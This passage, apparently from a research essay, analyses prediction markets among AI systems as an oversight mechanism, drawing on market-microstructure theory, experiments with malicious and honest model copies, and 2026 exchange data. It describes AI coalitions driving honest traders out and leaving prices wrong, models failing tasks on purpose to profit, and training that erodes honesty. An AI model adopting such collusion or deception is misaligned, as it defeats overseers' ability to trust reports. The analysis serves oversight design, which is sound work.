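| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
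| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when most participants were honest, though the margins of error overlap. The market did better when nearly all participants were malicious, but it was still only about ten points above chance.

The market's betting rules probably explain much of its resilience. Each trader had $100 for 50 questions and could stake almost all of it on one, so a trader that kept betting against the truth would soon have little left to bet. A debater, by contrast, can keep arguing however often it has been wrong. The market would lose the protection of limited budgets if an AI system with an outside stake had someone to refill its account or entered new copies with new money.

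In one test, the experimenters' program blocked malicious trades whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with two honest and eight malicious copies, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with one and nine. Begin and colleagues conclude that the cost of overturning a confident price deters adversaries, but the program blocked these trades; the models didn't choose to skip them. Because the program had access to the true answer, it stopped adversaries from pulling down a high price on that answer but never protected a high price on a wrong one. An overseer could not build such a rule without already having the answer.

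## Whether honest participants would stay in

The honest copies in Begin and colleagues' markets had to take part. In other markets, an honest participant may find trading unprofitable because others know more or because a coalition trades ahead of it. If it leaves, the overseer loses its information and a trader that could have corrected a false price.

### What insiders cost other traders

The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1985 how a market maker protects itself from traders who know more than it does. As in the earlier example of a market maker that has to break even, suppose that yes and no are equally likely, and that traders either know the answer or buy and sell at random. If a share m of them know it, then

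$$\Pr(\text{buy}\mid\text{yes})=m+\frac{1-m}{2}=\frac{1+m}{2},\qquad \Pr(\text{buy}\mid\text{no})=\frac{1-m}{2}.$$

These two probabilities add up to 1, so a market maker that receives a buy order should put the probability of yes at (1 + m)/2. To break even, it has to sell at that price, called the ask. By the same reasoning, it buys at (1 − m)/2, called the bid. The gap between the two prices, the spread, is m.

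If one honest participant joins with evidence that is right 70% of the time, it values the contract at 0.70 when that evidence favours yes. It buys only if the ask, (1 + m)/2, is below 0.70, so m must be below 0.4. If a fifth of the traders are informed, it pays 0.60 and expects to gain 0.10. If half are informed, the ask is 0.75 and it stays out. If all are informed (m = 1), the market closes. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) credits Copeland and Galai with the general result that an informed trader doesn't trade if its advantage is no larger than the spread.

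Waiting for a better price doesn't help. Each purchase multiplies the market maker's odds of yes by (1 + m)/(1 − m), while the participant's evidence multiplies the participant's own odds by 0.7/0.3. The participant gains by buying only if the second factor is larger, which again requires m to be below 0.4, whatever the price.

Departures can also cause further departures. A trader who buys or sells at random loses m/2 per contract, where m is the share of traders who are informed. Suppose there are 20 informed traders and 80 random ones, of whom 40 will tolerate a loss of up to 0.08 per contract and the other 40 a loss of up to 0.15. The loss starts at 0.10, so the first 40 leave. A third of the remaining traders are then informed, which raises the loss to 0.17, and the other 40 leave too.

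### How traders divide the subsidy

The LMSR has no spread. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) point out in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* that it offers everyone the price left by the last trade and treats all orders alike. Even a participant that is right only 51% of the time can expect a profit from trading, though only 0.02 at b = 100.

A participant that learns from the current price and understands how the others trade never expects to lose by moving the price to its own belief. If the facts settle the bet, later trades can't reduce its payment. But the participant earns nothing if others have already moved the price to that belief.

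Its income therefore depends on when it trades. Suppose six participants each have an independent test that is right 70% of the time. At b = 100, honest traders expect these average profits before paying for their tests:

| Place in the order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 8.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The six participants expect to earn 35.0 in total. If they trade in random order, each expects 5.8, which is enough to cover a test that costs 5. But if five of them form a coalition that always trades first, the sixth expects only 4.0 and does better by leaving. The coalition can drive the sixth out this way without lying. If the coalition can also see the sixth's test result, it can leave the sixth with nothing. Once the sixth has left, the coalition includes every remaining trader and can leave the price wrong until just before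 the market closes.

A participant that ignores the price can lose a lot of money. Suppose insiders have moved the price of the correct answer to 0.99, and this participant then moves it to 0.7 or 0.3, depending on its own test. Its expected loss is 60.1, which the insiders can collect by moving the price back. If it starts with 1,000, it can afford about 17 such trades on average. It loses money even though it reports its test result truthfully each time, because an LMSR rewards the best estimate given everything the participant can see, including the price.

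### Two ways of leaving

An independent participant, or its owner, decides whether to withdraw by comparing its expected profit with the cost of the work and with what it could earn elsewhere. The overseer can see that a participant has left, and the participant may come back if the payment rises.

A model in training can't withdraw, but its honest behaviour can disappear because another behaviour earns more. Suppose the model acts honestly with probability x and otherwise does something else, and that the two behaviours earn average rewards R_H and R_D. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, changes the log-odds of honesty on average in proportion to

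$$x(1-x)(R_H-R_D).$$

Honesty can therefore disappear even when it is profitable. In the earlier example with two software modules, Alice expected to earn 21.6 by trading honestly at once and 34.7 by letting Bob go first. An owner would accept 21.6 if the inspection cost less than that, but training would gradually teach Alice to wait instead of trading honestly at once.

Training can also teach a model to skip the work behind an honest estimate. If a test costs 5 and earns 4, a model whose reward includes both amounts loses 1 by running it, so it does better to skip the test and leave the price unchanged. The overseer then has the same number of participants, but fewer who have checked anything.

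Behaviour that training has removed is also slow to return. When x is 0.5, the factor x(1 − x) is 0.25, and when x is 0.001, it is about 250 times smaller. If the overseer corrects the payments at that point, the model rarely acts honestly, so it has few chances to learn that honesty now earns more. Tran and Yu's models similarly tried price wars too rarely to learn that they were profitable.

Selecting participants by profit isn't the same as selecting for honesty. In Galanis's markets, a trader's profit rose with its own general capability and fell with its group's. An overseer that kept the top earners might mainly keep the most capable models, and an honest but weaker model could drop out even if it had evidence the others lacked.

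### Who earns money in real markets

Markets can work well even when most participants lose money. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades on the betting exchange Polymarket between 2023 and 2025. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026), they kept the events, sizes and timing of each account's trades, randomly switched the direction of its bets 10,000 times, and checked whether its real profit was unusually high by comparison. They classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and attributed most price discovery to them.

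A test like this will class some lucky accounts as skilled. But 44% of the accounts classed as skilled on one set of events were classed as skilled again on another, compared with about 10% for mutual-fund managers in earlier studies, which is better evidence that the skill was real. Nechepurenko stresses that skill in this sense doesn't imply inside information, since a good analyst of public news would pass the same test.

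The skilled winners and the market makers together took a little over 30% of all gains. Most of the rest went to accounts the test classed as lucky, so profit alone is a poor guide to which traders know something. About 67% of accounts lost money. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that these losses fund the informed minority. An overseer can't count on AI systems to keep losing money, so it would have to provide that money itself.

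Bossaerts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a subsidised market, an LMSR with b = 150 that ran for 18 months and paid human forecasters about $105,000 in total. They identified traders as informed if they pushed the price back towards their own last estimate after others had moved it. On average, 7.3% of the traders in a market did this. Their trades made prices more accurate, while large trades by other traders made prices less accurate. The journal version, *Price formation in field prediction markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), reports that only the informed traders earned more, on average, than the minimum that theory predicts for an informed trader.

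The 7.3% probably understates how many people were informed. The method needs at least three trades by the same person, and among people who traded that often, the typical share was about a third. The method can also miss informed traders when prices are already good, because they have little to correct.

The informed traders also changed from question to question. The trader most often identified as informed met the method's test in 64 markets but failed it in 42 others. An overseer that dropped participants for earning nothing on one topic might lose the ones it needed for the next.

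Some AI traders stay out of a market even when it has no insiders. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) ran markets with ten GPT-5.2 traders, each of which began with $10,000 and could put money into other investments instead. The prompts gave half of them a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. In pilot runs, traders with a low tolerance rarely took part, so Maresca left them out of the main experiment. Because the prompts assigned that low tolerance, the result doesn't show how cautious the model is by default.

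An expected profit may not be enough to attract a cautious participant, since an honest trade in an LMSR can risk about twice what it stands to gain. If such a participant did trade, it would move the price only part of the way toward its own estimate.

Even the less cautious traders held back when their money would be tied up for a long time. They put 75% of their wealth into the market when bets settled in four days, but only 17% when bets settled in two years. The longer wait added just 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error, probably because every trader had good evidence and a few active traders were enough to keep prices accurate. The error would grow more in a market where only one participant had the evidence and that participant held back.

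### Whether insiders drove traders out in 2026

Insider trading scandals in 2026 made it possible to check the theory. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, argues that unchecked insiders make market makers widen their spreads, so uninformed traders leave and prices become less accurate. The large exchanges are a reasonable place to look for this effect because they no longer rely on formulas like the LMSR. According to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), they use order books, in which traders post the prices at which they will buy and sell, and the spread varies with market conditions.

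The best data come from *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), which analysed 41.6 million trades on the exchange Kalshi up to March 2026. It compared markets about a single company or person, where insiders are most likely, with markets on broad subjects such as inflation or share indices. A given amount of one-sided trading moved prices more in the first group, a sign that more of it was informed. But half the gap between buying and selling prices was only about 0.7 to 1.2 cents wider in that group in the most recent quotes, and the full sample showed no clear difference.

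The half-spread averaged about 3 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that a market maker selling a contract at 50 cents needs a half-spread of 10 cents to break even if a fifth of its customers are informed, and Glosten and Milgrom's model gives the same figure. Market makers still stayed, and they earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets and 0.82 cents in broad ones, by a measure that assumes they hold every contract until it settles.

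Optimistic bettors covered market makers' losses to better-informed traders. In single-name markets, the traders who accepted a posted price bought yes 60% of the time, although only 31% of these trades were in markets where yes won. In one market, people bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bet that he wouldn't. Market makers still made $29,274 because other people kept buying yes.

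Market makers didn't always earn enough from optimists to cover their losses to better-informed traders. Another market asked whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and some traders realised that this would not count. They bet heavily on no, and market makers lost $75,754 over the life of the market.

Traders did not visibly leave in large numbers either. Reuters, in *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026), reported that Kalshi had flagged more than 400 suspicious trades by mid-May, over twice as many as it investigated in all of 2025, while trading volumes across prediction markets jumped. This evidence is weaker than the data on spreads, because volume could rise even as careful traders left if enough newcomers replaced them.

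Spreads can also stay narrow while less-informed participants lose income. Oberle and Berriaud (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, studied markets with two to four market makers, one of which had better information. On average, its rivals never widened their spreads in response, but profits shifted between the makers. An overseer that watched only the spread could miss when honest participants stopped earning enough to stay in.

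The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't support Dubach's prediction for public exchanges, but an oversight market may lack the optimistic bettors who kept those exchanges going. Those bettors come mainly for entertainment. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that sports accounted for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi. The exchange's early weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations attracted an average of only $8,000 each. In one of them, traders put the chance of German case numbers passing a threshold at 3%, a week before Omicron arrived and the numbers passed it.

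### Keeping honest participants in

An overseer can raise b, which increases all trading profits in the same proportion. In the example with six tests, b = 125 would raise the sixth participant's expected profit from 4.0 to 5.0, just enough to pay for its test. But the overseer's expected cost would rise from 35.0 to 43.7, and nearly all the extra money would go to the coalition. If the coalition already had the sixth participant's evidence, no value of b would be large enough. In training, a larger b multiplies the profits from honest and dishonest trading equally, so it doesn't change which is higher. It helps when the advantage of dishonest behaviour comes from outside the market.

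A direct payment costs less. The overseer could keep b at 100 and pay the sixth participant 1 towards its test. In Maresca's experiment, paying interest on money tied up for two years raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. But a fee for turning up would attract participants that do no work, and an owner could enter extra copies to collect it several times. The overseer should instead pay for work it can verify, such as a completed test with a full log. A flat fee also does nothing to preserve honesty in training, because it adds the same amount to R_H and R_D and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

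The overseer may be able to change the order of trading at no extra cost. If it draws the order at random, the coalition can't always go first, and the sixth participant expects 5.8 again, while the overseer's total payment stays the same. The overseer doesn't need to know who is honest, but it must stop the coalition from entering extra copies to get more places in the draw.

Restricting insiders would protect the income of less-informed participants, but could remove the information that the overseer is paying for. Macey and Enriques (2026) make this argument about public prediction markets in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. They would let lawfully informed people trade, because these markets' main product is an accurate price, but would ban contracts on events that traders can influence, much as the law refuses to recognise life insurance taken out on a stranger.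 By this reasoning, an overseer should let the AI system that wrote a program bet on whether the program contains a fault, but not on whether it will fail its own next task, since it could fail on purpose.

Insiders can also be hard to identify from prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses a method for measuring how much information reached the price before the news became public, but the method gave a result for only 88 of 12,708 Polymarket markets. An overseer that controls which files each participant can read is better placed to identify insiders than an exchange is, but it may still not know what a model can work out from those files.

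The overseer could use that control to give an honest participant private evidence. If the sixth participant had a private test that was right 90% of the time, it would expect to earn 18.7 even after the coalition had traded. But the overseer would be paying for information it already held, and if it could read the test result itself, it could set a better opening price instead. Private evidence is more useful when the overseer can't interpret it, as with some raw logs. The overseer also doesn't have to know in advance which participants are honest, because it could give each one different logs. Every participant would then have information to sell, though those whose logs make sense only in combination would again have a reason to wait for one another.
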